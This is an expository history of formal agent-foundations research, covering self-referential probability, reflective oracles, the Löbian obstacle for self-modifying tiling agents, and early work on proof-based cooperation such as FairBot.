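Abram Demski, who had been working on a similar theory, worried that the reflection principle ran in only one direction. Some older theories of truth keep only half of Tarski's equivalence, in which φ implies True('φ') but not the reverse. These theories count too many sentences as true, sometimes both a sentence and its negation. Christiano answered that coherence prevents this, because the system cannot be certain that one number lies in two non-overlapping ranges. He added that the converse principle supplies the other direction except at the endpoints. He did not mind the remaining gap because, as a programmer, he never relied on exact comparisons between decimal numbers.

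Others asked whether closed ranges, with ≤ throughout, would give an equivalence. The authors had tried this without success, and the 30% sentence shows why it cannot work. If P(W) were 0.3 or more, the system would be certain that P('W') is at least 0.3, and therefore that W is false. If P(W) were less than 0.3, the system would be certain of W. Both cases are contradictory, so a consistent system has to be slightly imprecise about its own probabilities.

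### What the theorem does not provide

A reasoning machine would need to calculate its probabilities, but the theorem gives no way to do so, and no such method can exist for coherent assignments. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) explains that coherent assignments give probability 1 to every true statement about what a computation outputs, so they cannot represent uncertainty about a calculation that has not been run. A reply under Yudkowsky's announcement gives a stronger result, that no program can assign a probability above one half to every theorem of PA and below one half to every sentence that PA refutes. The difficulty therefore comes from certainty about all theorems, and relaxing the reflection principle would not remove it.

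The system also does not know that it obeys the reflection principle. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, found this by considering a sentence G with G ↔ P('G') < 1. If P(G) were below 1, the system would be certain that P('G') < 1, and hence certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. So P(G) is 1. The system is therefore certain that P('G') is below 1, which is false of its real probability, though only by an infinitesimal amount. Armstrong asked what would happen if the system could follow this argument itself. It would conclude that P('G') is 1 and that G is false, contradicting its certainty that G is true.

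Christiano replied that the system cannot carry out the argument. It assigns probability 1 to each individual statement, such as 0.99 < P('G'), but probability 0 to the general principle "for all sentences and all ranges, reflection holds". PA is in a similar position with its soundness schema. This is a serious limitation for MIRI's purpose, since an agent cannot list in advance the conclusions it will have to trust from a successor. The draft left open whether some weaker form of reflection could be true of P, have probability 1 under P, and still be useful.

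Philosophical work has met the same obstacle. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) starts from minimal axioms for a probability predicate that can apply to sentences about probability, and considers adding the principle "if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1". Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". If λ had probability 1, then by the principle it would be certain that λ has probability 1, and therefore certain that λ is false, which is a contradiction. So λ does not have probability 1. But λ is equivalent to that conclusion, so the theory has proved λ, and everything the theory proves has probability 1, which is again a contradiction. The theory therefore cannot consistently include the principle as an axiom. The proof does not show that the principle is false in every model, so here too a principle might hold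 even though the theory cannot state it as an axiom.

The draft's title overstates the theorem. In early March, MIRI described the result as what seemed to be the first definition of truth expressive enough for a system to use in reasoning about itself. But P is a new symbol constrained by axioms, not a formula built from the language's existing symbols, as tickli also pointed out. Tarski's theorem still applies to definitions that use such a formula. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that it rules out any definition in arithmetic of Gaifman–Snir probabilities over a language that adds empirical terms to arithmetic. The probability of a statement about all numbers is then the limit of the probabilities of statements about the first n numbers as n grows, which excludes nonstandard numbers. Such probabilities also give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, so a formula for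 them would provide a formula for arithmetical truth. Christiano and his colleagues had to accept nonstandard numbers to get their result.

Yudkowsky did not present the theorem as a solution to the Löbian obstacle. A solution would require a version of the theory that a computer could run and a worked example of an agent using it to modify itself. In April MIRI reported that participants in the second workshop were investigating whether the result could overcome the obstacle. Christiano lectured on the idea at Harvard on 15 October, according to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013), and MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists a report by Jeremy Hahn that applies it to scientific induction.

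### Drescher's example

Gary Drescher, an AI researcher interested in decision theory, considered an agent that uses the new probabilities to make a choice. Let G be a sentence with G ↔ P('G') < 0.1, so P(G) = 0.1 by the same reasoning as for the 30% sentence. Action A yields 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true. Action B always yields 5. With a 90% chance that G is false, A yields 9 on average, so the agent should take it.

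Drescher found an assignment that seems to satisfy every requirement and still leads the agent to take B. The agent is certain to choose B, so P("the agent chooses A") is 0. The reflection principle then requires the system to be certain that this probability is smaller than every positive fraction, but allows it to be infinitesimal. To evaluate A, the agent uses the probability that G is true given that it chooses A, which means dividing one infinitesimal by another. The principle doesn't limit this ratio. If the agent believes the ratio is above one half, A appears to be worth less than 5, so the agent takes B, consistent with the assignment. This is a "5-and-10" problem, in which an agent rejects a good action because of a false belief about its consequences, and never tests the belief.

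Fallenstein had met similar cases and doubted that a stronger principle would help. If the reflection principle also had to hold on the assumption that the agent takes A, then under that assumption the agent would know its own probabilities, including those that make B the better choice, so it would not take A. Fallenstein suggested that the agent could calculate the utility of each action directly, instead of asking what is likely given that it takes the action. Agents that reason this way about one another would play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Fallenstein believed, without having checked the proof carefully, that every Nash equilibrium would correspond to some assignment that obeys the reflection principle.

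### The set theory that did not appear

Another result was announced from the November workshop. In the late nineteenth century, mathematicians assumed that every property determines a set, the set of all things that have it. Bertrand Russell showed that this principle, called unrestricted comprehension, is inconsistent, because the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself exactly if it were not. Modern set theory avoids the paradox by restricting which properties determine sets.

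Probability offers another way out of Russell's paradox. One could require that for every property there be a set S such that the probability that x is in S equals the probability that x has the property. Russell's set R is then as likely to be a member of itself as not, so both probabilities are one half. Earlier logicians had tried something similar with fuzzy sets, in which membership comes in degrees, but those theories turned out to be incompatible with mathematical induction. On 7 March 2013 MIRI stated that the workshop had produced a probabilistic set theory with unrestricted comprehension that was strong enough for ordinary mathematics. When it released the draft on truth later that month, it described a paper on the set theory as forthcoming. Yudkowsky was much more cautious in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, mentioning only "whispers" of such a theory and warning that it could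 easily fail. The paper on the set theory does not seem to have appeared, and without a proof MIRI's announcement is best read as a hope.

### Reflective oracles

The work on self-referential probability went in two directions. Among philosophers, Catrin Campbell-Moore cited the MIRI draft but returned to leaving some sentences undefined. Her paper *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, which assigns truth values in stages and may never reach the paradoxical sentences. A sentence that the process does not reach may be assigned only the range from 0 to 1, not a single probability. This avoids infinitesimals but gives up the precise value that Christiano's approach assigns to the 30% sentence.

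The other line of work carried out Fallenstein's suggestion about games. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considered programs that need to predict one another. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that can read each other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes. No pair of definite choices can be right either, because the loser should have predicted the other's choice and chosen differently.

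The paper gives the programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions. Each question is whether a program M outputs 1 with a probability above some fraction p. M may flip coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle is reflective if it always answers yes when M's probability of outputting 1 is above p, and always answers no when that probability is below p. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

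That freedom is enough to avoid the liar paradox. Let M be a program that asks the oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle can answer yes or no with equal probability. M then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the borderline case in which random answers are allowed. The 30% sentence has the same structure, but its uncertainty comes from an infinitesimal difference instead of a coin flip. The proof that a reflective oracle exists also uses Kakutani's theorem.

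An agent can use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose it has to choose between action 0 and action 1, which lead to outcomes worth u₀ and u₁ on a scale from 0 to 1. Let E be a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. This probability is above one half exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether it is above one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. If action 0 is worth 1 and action 1 is worth 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, and the agent chooses action 0. When the outcome depends on what other agents do, E simulates those agents, which can use the same oracle.

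Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on the questions they ask, and that every Nash equilibrium arises from some reflective oracle. In Matching Pennies, both players choose heads half the time. The randomness comes from the oracle's borderline answers, so the agents need no special instruction to randomise. The players are ordinary programs in a world that is itself a program, whereas game theory normally takes a list of players as given.

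This result covers less than the 2013 theorem, because the oracle answers questions only about what programs output, not about arbitrary mathematical sentences, but it comes much closer to being computable. For a finite set of n questions, where the programs consult the oracle only about questions in the set and at most B times each, the paper constructs a game with n(2B + 1) players whose Nash equilibria give the answers. Any method for finding equilibria will then produce that part of the oracle. No program can compute the full oracle, but in 2016 Jan Leike and colleagues showed that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can print guesses that eventually converge on the right answer, although nobody can tell when they are close enough.

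### Later work, 2025 and 2026

Leike's paper addressed a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had raised in 1993. Players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule learn to predict one another if each gives some probability, however small, to what the others actually do. Kalai and Lehrer called this a grain of truth. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Small classes are easy to find. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one such class contains the strategies that cooperate up to some fixed round, or forever, but switch permanently to defection as soon as anyone defects. A player who believes that the other uses one of these strategies does best by using one too. But this class works for a single game that the players already know, and a series of impossibility theorems suggested that larger classes would fail.

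In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues proved that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class, which includes every computable strategy. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players whose beliefs range over this class approach an equilibrium in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. When the players do not know the game either, the result holds for agents that pick a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and act on it for a while. Wyeth and colleagues also corrected the 2016 paper, which two of them had co-written. It had dealt mainly with unknown games and had not correctly stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

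*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies a similar construction to agents that predict the whole world, including themselves. That world may contain other agents that use the same predictor, so the paper defines an oracle that answers questions about the predictor's own forecasts and proves that a consistent version exists.

The problem of a predictor that is part of what it predicts also arises in Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of forecasting a sequence of bits. It averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses in some class, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. In the usual version, no program can compute the resulting predictor, so no program can use its forecasts as part of a hypothesis. An ordinary oracle that made the forecasts computable would also add harder hypotheses, and the best predictor for those would be uncomputable even with that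 oracle. With a reflective oracle, the predictor is one of the hypotheses it averages over.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, used this to show that such a predictor learns partial patterns. For example, every second bit of a sequence might repeat the one before it, while the other bits follow no computable rule. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even this repetition, because no computable hypothesis describes the whole sequence. The proof that the reflective predictor succeeds uses a hybrid hypothesis, which predicts the repeated bits with certainty and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the rest. A program can compute those forecasts with the oracle's help, so the hybrid is one of the hypotheses the predictor averages over.

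If the hybrid takes K bits to describe in terms of the predictor's forecasts, the predictor gives any sequence at least 2^−(K+C) times the probability that the hybrid gives it, where C is a constant. The two make identical forecasts on the unpredictable bits, so the whole difference comes from the repeated bits. On those bits, the predictor's total loss, which is the sum of −ln of the probability it gave to each correct bit, is at most (K + C) ln 2. This limit doesn't depend on the sequence's length, so the predictor's confidence in the repeated bits approaches 1. Kusum also constructed a predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in its class, and no others.

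## Agents that build copies of themselves: April to October 2013

Probabilistic reflection did not remove the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff addressed it directly, using ordinary logic, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They had refined the work with Bárász and Christiano at the workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. MIRI released a draft of about 20,000 words in June and a revised version in October.

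A tiling agent is an agent whose decision rule allows it to build a successor with the same rule and goal. That successor can build another, and the pattern repeats like tiles across a floor. An AI that rewrites its own code is a special case, since it builds a successor on its own hardware and lets the successor replace it.

Yudkowsky explained the interest in proof when he announced the draft in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. The danger is that each modification brings a new risk of catastrophic failure. If each of 1,000 modifications had an independent 1% chance of corrupting the goal, the goal would survive them all only about once in 23,000 attempts. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves this kind of risk, but a proof avoids it because if the axioms are true, so is every conclusion, however many steps lead to it. He also expected the early modifications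 to happen inside a computer chip, an environment regular enough for proofs to describe.

### Parent and offspring

The model has a parent, A1, and an offspring, A0, which A1 could build. They share a goal, G, which an outcome either meets or doesn't, and both reason in a formal theory T, such as PA plus a description of their surroundings. In the paper's toy example, the world contains two registers, each holding a number, and G is that the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12.

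An agent takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action either achieves G or leaves the world undisturbed. For example, A0 may write 2 and 6 in the registers, because T proves that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12. If A0 finds no action that it can prove acceptable, it does nothing. The rule allows for an undisturbed world so that A1 has to show only that A0 will do no harm, not that it will succeed.

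Building A0 is one of A1's own actions, so it has to meet the same standard. Let Safe(b) stand for "if A0 takes action b, then G holds afterwards or the world stays undisturbed". A1 would like to prove the following lines in T:

1. If A1 builds A0, then A0 takes an action b only if □Safe(b). A1 can establish this by examining A0's code.
2. For every action b, □Safe(b) → Safe(b). **This line needs the soundness schema for T.**
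3. If A1 builds A0, then A0 takes an action b only if Safe(b), from lines 1 and 2.
4. If A1 builds A0 and A0 takes an action, then G holds afterwards or the world stays undisturbed, from line 3 and the meaning of Safe(b).
5. If A1 builds A0 and A0 takes no action, the world stays undisturbed.
6. If A1 builds A0, then G holds afterwards or the world stays undisturbed, from lines 4 and 5.

A1 needs the proof in line 6 before it may build A0. Every line except the second is routine. If T proved line 2 for all actions, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that everything A0 could do is safe, including writing 3 and 5.

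A simplified version of the register example shows how little A1 needs to prove. Suppose A0 writes x and y only when it has a proof that x + y = 8 and x × y = 12. To rule out that A0 writes 3 and 5, A1 needs the statement "if T proves that 3 × 5 = 12, then 3 × 5 = 12". T can easily prove that 3 × 5 is not 12, so this statement is equivalent to the consistency of T. By Gödel's second theorem, A1 cannot prove that in T.

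The same gap appears when agents compare better and worse outcomes. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes agents that each have a trusted fallback action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only with a proof that its expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability) is at least that of the fallback. To approve a successor with the same design, the agent again needs the soundness schema. If it had the schema for its own theory, Löb's theorem would let it prove that the successor's fallback was the worst action available, and any suggestion would pass.

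The obstacle does not depend on arithmetic either. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) considers logics in which the box means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". Many of them assume that the agent knows whatever the logic proves, draws the consequences of what it knows, and knows that it knows what it knows. These assumptions correspond to P1, P2 and P3 in the proof of Löb's theorem. If the agent can also form sentences about itself, Löb's theorem follows. Adding "whatever the agent knows is true", or merely "the agent's beliefs are consistent", then makes the logic contradictory. The standard logics of knowledge and belief all add one or the other, so the paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

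Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved a more general limit in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. No program that always reaches a verdict on self-modifications can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else. Their proof constructs a candidate that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. The limit still holds if the test can use randomness and make occasional errors. An agent that demands proofs in a sound theory never accepts a bad modification, so it has to reject some good ones. The Löbian obstacle is more troubling than this result suggests, because it makes the agent reject a plain copy of itself, which nobody designed to defeat the test.

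### Ever weaker theories

A1 can approve A0 if A0 reasons in a weaker theory. Let T₀ be T, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the soundness schema for Tₙ. If A1 reasons in T₁ and A0 in T₀, line 2 is an axiom of A1's theory and A1 can complete the proof. But in Fallenstein and Soares's example, an agent that starts in T₇ can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches T₀, where the series has no weaker theory for a successor to use.

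Starting with a stronger theory does not make the chain of successors endless. If the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on are all combined into a single theory, an agent using it can trust every one of them. It can approve a successor that uses T₁₀₀₀ or T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but it has to choose a particular number, and the countdown from there is finite. The series can continue beyond the combined theory, with stages numbered by the ordinals, which extend counting past the infinite, but any descending sequence of ordinals still ends after finitely many steps.

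Each step down also weakens the theory mathematically. The paper's soundness schema covers formulas with a blank for a number, as well as complete sentences: for every n, if T₀ proves φ(n), then φ(n). T₁ can therefore infer "for every n, φ(n)" from "for every n, T₀ proves φ(n)", which T₀ often cannot do.

The paper illustrates the loss with Goodstein sequences. Each starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. The term after that comes from writing the result in powers of 3, replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for a very long time, but it also reaches 0, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits.

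Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove this. PA can prove it for any particular starting number, and can also prove that it has a proof for every starting number. If T₀ is PA, T₁ can prove it for all starting numbers at once. So an agent using T₁ could approve a machine whose safety depends on every Goodstein sequence reaching 0, while its successor using PA could not prove that the machine is safe.

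### A repair that permits everything

Another approach leaves the theory alone and changes the rule for acting. Perhaps an agent should accept an action if it is safe, or if T proves that it is safe, or if T proves that T proves that it is safe, and so on. The diagonal lemma supplies a formula OK(b) that seems to cover all these cases at once. T proves that

OK(b) ↔ (Safe(b) or □OK(b))

and the agents now act on proofs of OK(b) instead of Safe(b). A1 has no trouble going from □OK(b) to OK(b), because the definition of OK allows it.

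T proves □OK(b) → OK(b), so by Löb's theorem it also proves OK(b) for every action b, safe or not. The agent may therefore write 3 and 5 in the registers or take any other action. The formula behaves like Henkin's sentence, which is provable only because it asserts its own provability.

Requiring that some finite number of boxes lead to Safe(b), without specifying the number, blocks this but brings back the original obstacle. A1 can prove that A0 acts only if T proves "some number of boxes is enough", but A1 has to trust T to conclude that such a number exists.

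### Why the obstacle needs three principles

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out three principles for self-modifying agents. An agent that gives up any one of them can avoid the obstacle.

Under the Vingean principle, an agent should be able to approve a successor without knowing which actions the successor will take. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who argued that people cannot predict in detail what a smarter mind will do. Similarly, the programmers of a strong chess program cannot foresee its moves, but they know that it looks for moves that win. In the model, A1 may reason about all of A0's possible actions together, but its proof may not rely on predicting that A0 will take a particular action. Without this restriction, A1 could run A0's search itself, find that A0 will write 2 and 6, and check the sums. A1 would then not need the soundness schema,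 but it would gain nothing by building A0.

Under the tiling principle, an agent should be able to approve successors very similar to itself. Most changes to a program leave most of it intact, so an agent that could approve only very different successors would be a poor model of a self-improving agent. Without this principle, A1 can build an offspring with a weaker theory and accept the countdown.

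The naturalistic principle requires an agent to treat itself as part of the world and to judge changes to its own code by the same standard as any other action. An agent that drops this principle can use two standards. It must prove that an action on the outside world achieves G, but for a change to its own code it need only prove that the changed agent will follow these same two standards. A1 can then approve A0 by inspecting A0's code, without checking whether A0's conclusions are true. This resembles the OK rule but doesn't permit everything, because an action on the outside world still needs a proof that it achieves G.

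The weak point is the boundary between inside and outside. A new processor crosses that boundary when the agent connects it to itself. If the inner standard forbids some change to the agent's code, the agent could build an outside machine that makes the change.

### Herreshoff's descending theories

An agent that keeps all three principles seems to need an endless series of theories, each of which assumes that the next is sound. In such a series, U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, every theory contains T, and each Uₙ has the soundness schema for Uₙ₊₁ as additional axioms. The diagonal lemma makes it possible to define these theories, although each refers to the next without end.

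Theories of this simple kind are all inconsistent. Suppose that T proved them all inconsistent. Every Uₙ contains T, so Uₙ would prove that Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. But Uₙ also proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, because it includes the soundness schema for Uₙ₊₁. So every Uₙ would be inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves "if T proves that all these theories are inconsistent, then they are". By Löb's theorem, T proves that they are all inconsistent, and if T is sound, they are.

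Herreshoff's solution was to put a condition on the trust. It uses ZF, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms for sets, which are strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics and can prove PA consistent. The new axioms of Uₙ are:

**If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then, for every number x, if Uₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).**

For any particular n, T can check the condition by decoding n. If ZF is consistent, the condition always holds, so U₀ proves the soundness schema for U₁, U₁ proves it for U₂, and so on. A1 can reason in U₀ and build a successor that reasons in U₁, which can build another that reasons in U₂. But when T is PA, it cannot prove that the condition holds for all n, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent. The argument against the simpler theories had to cover all of them at once, so T can no longer carry it out.

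This removes one route to a contradiction, but there might be others. To rule them out, suppose that U₀ proved a contradiction. One of the axioms in the proof would have to be false. T's axioms are true, so the false one would be a conditional axiom whose condition holds and whose conclusion fails. The number 0 would then not code a contradiction in ZF, and U₁ would prove something false. The same reasoning would apply to U₁'s proof, then to U₂'s, and so on through the series. No number would code a contradiction in ZF, so ZF would be consistent.

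ZF can define truth for T's language, which this argument requires, so ZF can prove "if U₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". If U₀ were inconsistent, ZF could also prove that inconsistency, and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. U₀ is therefore consistent as long as ZF is.

A strange drawback of the construction is that every Uₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent. To see why, suppose we add to every Uₙ the statement that ZF is consistent. All the conditions then hold together and each enlarged theory proves the next consistent, so by the earlier argument the enlarged theories are inconsistent. If adding a statement makes a theory inconsistent, the theory already proves that statement false.

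An agent using U₀ can therefore prove that 0 does not code a contradiction in ZF, that 1 does not, and so on, while also proving that some number does. As with the 30% sentence, this is consistent only because the number may be nonstandard. But it could mislead the agent in practice, because the agent can prove that a program searching for a contradiction in ZF will eventually stop. If the agent's goal were for a lamp to light up at some time, it could approve a machine that switches on the lamp when the search stops. The search would never stop, so the lamp would stay dark. Fallenstein and Soares describe a later infinite sequence that contains only sound theories, but an agent using one of these theories can trust the next only about a restricted class of statements.

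### Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein found a way for every agent in the chain to use the same theory. It adds to T a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. The resulting theory, Tκ, has these additional axioms:

**If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ is true when κ − 1 replaces κ.**

As in the paper's other schemas, φ may also contain a blank for a number. The agents' proofs work the same way whatever number κ is, just as a parametrically polymorphic function in programming works the same way whatever type of data it receives.

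If T is sound, a short induction shows that the axioms of Tκ are true for every ordinary value of κ:

- When κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 fails, so the new axioms are trivially true.
- Suppose that the axioms are true when κ is n, and that Tκ proves φ. A proof from true axioms has a true conclusion, so φ is true when κ is n.
- Now let κ be n + 1. The new axioms require φ to be true when κ − 1 replaces κ, and κ − 1 is n. The previous step established this, so the axioms are also true when κ is n + 1.

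Tκ is therefore consistent, and anything it proves that does not mention κ is true of the ordinary numbers. Unlike Herreshoff's theories, it does not prove that ZF is inconsistent. It is also compatible with Löb's theorem. Tκ proves "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent", but it cannot prove that κ > 0, because its axioms are true when κ is 0.

To use Tκ, the agents need a goal that they can divide into time steps. Each agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action keeps the world safe for the next κ steps. Suppose that κ is 3, that a step is one day and that A1 acts on Monday. A1 must prove that Monday through Wednesday will be safe. A0 will act on Tuesday only if it can prove that Tuesday through Thursday will be safe. Because A1's axioms replace κ with κ − 1, A1 can rely on that proof only for Tuesday and Wednesday. It checks Monday itself, which completes the three days.

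The calculation works for any positive κ, since A1 loses one step by trusting A0 and regains it because A0 acts one step later. If κ is 0, A1 has nothing to prove. A1 can therefore approve A0 without knowing κ, and A0 can approve its own successor in the same way. Anyone who follows the induction can choose an arbitrarily large κ and conclude that the chain stays safe for any number of steps.

The agent cannot draw that conclusion. No fact about its surroundings determines κ, and for all it can prove, κ might be 0. It acts as though only the next κ steps mattered, and as though it made no difference whether its successors reasoned soundly after that. A person who held such beliefs would seem very odd, even if none of them led to a bad action. Dividing a goal into steps also restricts which goals the agent can have. "The dam never floods the valley" divides easily into days, but "someone eventually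 repairs the dam" does not, because no single day without a repair violates it.

Parametric polymorphism outlasted the descending theories. According to notes released by Open Philanthropy, it passed peer review, and Fallenstein and Soares presented it at a 2014 conference on artificial general intelligence.

### How far the two methods go

Both methods keep the agents' mathematics at least as strong as T while letting a chain of agents continue without end. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also wanted an agent that knows something is provable to use that knowledge sensibly, but the results on this goal are weaker.

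Among other things, they asked for naturalistic trust, which means giving a result from an outside system the same weight as the same result computed internally. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) illustrates the problem using the example of a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs. The assistant reasons in the same theory as the machine and reports that it has proved the sentence the machine needs before it can act. The machine knows that the report is correct, so it knows that the sentence is provable. Without the soundness schema, however, it cannot conclude that the sentence is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed.

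Weaver, a mathematician who attended the December 2013 workshop, pointed out that an agent could accept "A is provable" as permission to do whatever A permits. But this amended rule fails when the agent can prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. The agent ought to be allowed to act whichever half holds, but the rule doesn't permit it. Cameron Freer had suggested this version of the problem to Weaver.

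The paper also set reflectively coherent belief as a goal, meaning that a theory that proves "for every n, I prove φ(n)" should also prove "for every n, φ(n)". PA fails this test for Goodstein sequences. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought that their descending theories would pass, but Weaver showed that no consistent theory can pass if it includes PA and its axioms can be listed mechanically.

Weaver's proof takes φ(n) to be "n does not code a contradiction in this theory". The theory can prove that, for every n, it proves φ(n). If n does not code a contradiction, the theory can prove φ(n) by calculation. If n does code one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n). A reflectively coherent theory could then conclude that no number codes a contradiction, which would prove its own consistency. Herreshoff's theories are reflectively coherent only from one theory to the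 next, so if U₀ proves "for every n, U₁ proves φ(n)", it also proves "for every n, φ(n)".

| Property | Descending theories | Parametric polymorphism |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of successors without end | Yes | Yes |
| Mathematics never weaker than T | Yes | Yes, with the same theory throughout |
| Naturalistic trust | In results from T or the next theory, but not from the agent's own theory | Only on the condition that κ > 0 |
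| Reflectively coherent belief | Only about what the next theory proves | Only on the condition that κ > 0 |

Weaver called both constructions "clever" but thought they had a "nonstandard flavor". He suspected that any solution would share this flavor unless someone changed the problem in a basic way. His proposed alternative, which uses a predicate for what an agent is entitled to assert, also relies on numbers without definite values.

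Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote in their abstract that their methods avoid the obstacle by technical means and only partly address the underlying puzzles about rational belief. They did not propose that a real agent should reason in Herreshoff's theories or in Tκ. The constructions were valuable because they showed that the obstacle is not an impossibility theorem, since proof-based agents can approve successors indefinitely without becoming inconsistent or falling below a fixed level of strength.

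### Sensors, probabilities and limited computation

The later parts of the paper test the approach in less artificial settings, where problems soon appear. In the basic model, A1 knows everything about the world that A0 will know. If A0 has sensors, A1 has to approve A0 without knowing what the sensors will show. A1 could examine every combination of readings in advance, but 30 two-state sensors have more than a billion combinations.

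It would be better for A1 to reason that A0's sensors report the truth and that whatever A0 infers from true reports is also true. The paper expresses this in set theory, where A1 can talk about truth in a mathematical model of the surroundings. But an agent that wants to approve A1 then needs a stronger set theory, so each new agent must again use a weaker theory than the one before it. The paper presents parametric polymorphism as a likely fix but does not prove that it works.

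Probabilities cause a deeper problem. In logic, new information never undoes a proof, so an agent can let an untrusted program search for proofs and check only what the program hands over. At worst, the program withholds a good proof and the agent misses an opportunity. Probabilistic conclusions lack this protection because new information can change them. Suppose an agent accepts any bet worth at least $20 on average, and a bet on a fair coin pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails. The average is $30, so the agent accepts. If it learns that the coin has landed tails, the bet is worth only $10 and it should refuse. An untrusted program with access to the result could therefore cause a bad decision by withholding it.

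The paper avoids this by making the agent observe every uncertain quantity before it acts, which leaves little use for probabilities. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the extension very crude and left open what rule a self-modifying agent should follow when it reasons with probabilities. Researchers were still working on that question in 2025, when Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's *Understanding Trust* sketched conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility preserve their properties.

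The last problem is what an agent with limited computing power should aim for. It can find the best possible action only in the simplest situations, so it cannot generally follow the rule "maximise expected utility". The rule used in most of the paper accepts any action that is good enough, which can permit absurd waste. Suppose that an agent requires an expected utility of 2 × 10¹⁵ and finds an action worth 10¹⁶. The rule allows it to take that action with 30% probability, do nothing with 60% probability, and destroy 10¹⁶ units of value with 10% probability, because the expected utility of this lottery is 2 × 10¹⁵.

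Third, the agent could start with a default plan and replace it whenever it can prove that another plan is better. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had used such a rule in his Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it proves that the rewrite is an improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered an agent of this kind facing an asteroid that would wipe out humanity, with "do nothing" as its default. The first better plan it finds might save 1,000 people and then shut the agent down. Because this is better than doing nothing, the agent may adopt it immediately and never find the plan that would have saved everyone.

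Yudkowsky acknowledged in his announcement that this was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compared the paper to a description of how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a description is a long way from a working chess program, but someone who cannot give it does not yet understand the problem. He did not claim to be certain that the same is true of self-modification.

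## Cooperation by proof and the theory of decisions: April and September 2013

Löb's theorem makes it hard for an agent to trust its successor. At the April 2013 workshop it also turned out to be useful, because it lets programs that can read each other's code cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each program earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. Defecting therefore earns a program one point more than cooperating, whatever the other program does.

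Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, goes back to work by J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee in the 1980s. The workshop participants called it CliqueBot. Tennenholtz also proved, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* recounts, that programs of this type can support any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on that player. But two CliqueBots defect against each other if one has an extra comment in its code, or if one is written in Python and the other in C++. A list of approved programs would help a little, but someone would have to draw it up in advance. The programs also can't simply run each other's code, because neither would ever finish, as in Matching Pennies.

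### FairBot

In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, who later took part in the September workshop, described a more flexible program, FairBot, on LessWrong. FairBot searches for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. As long as PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

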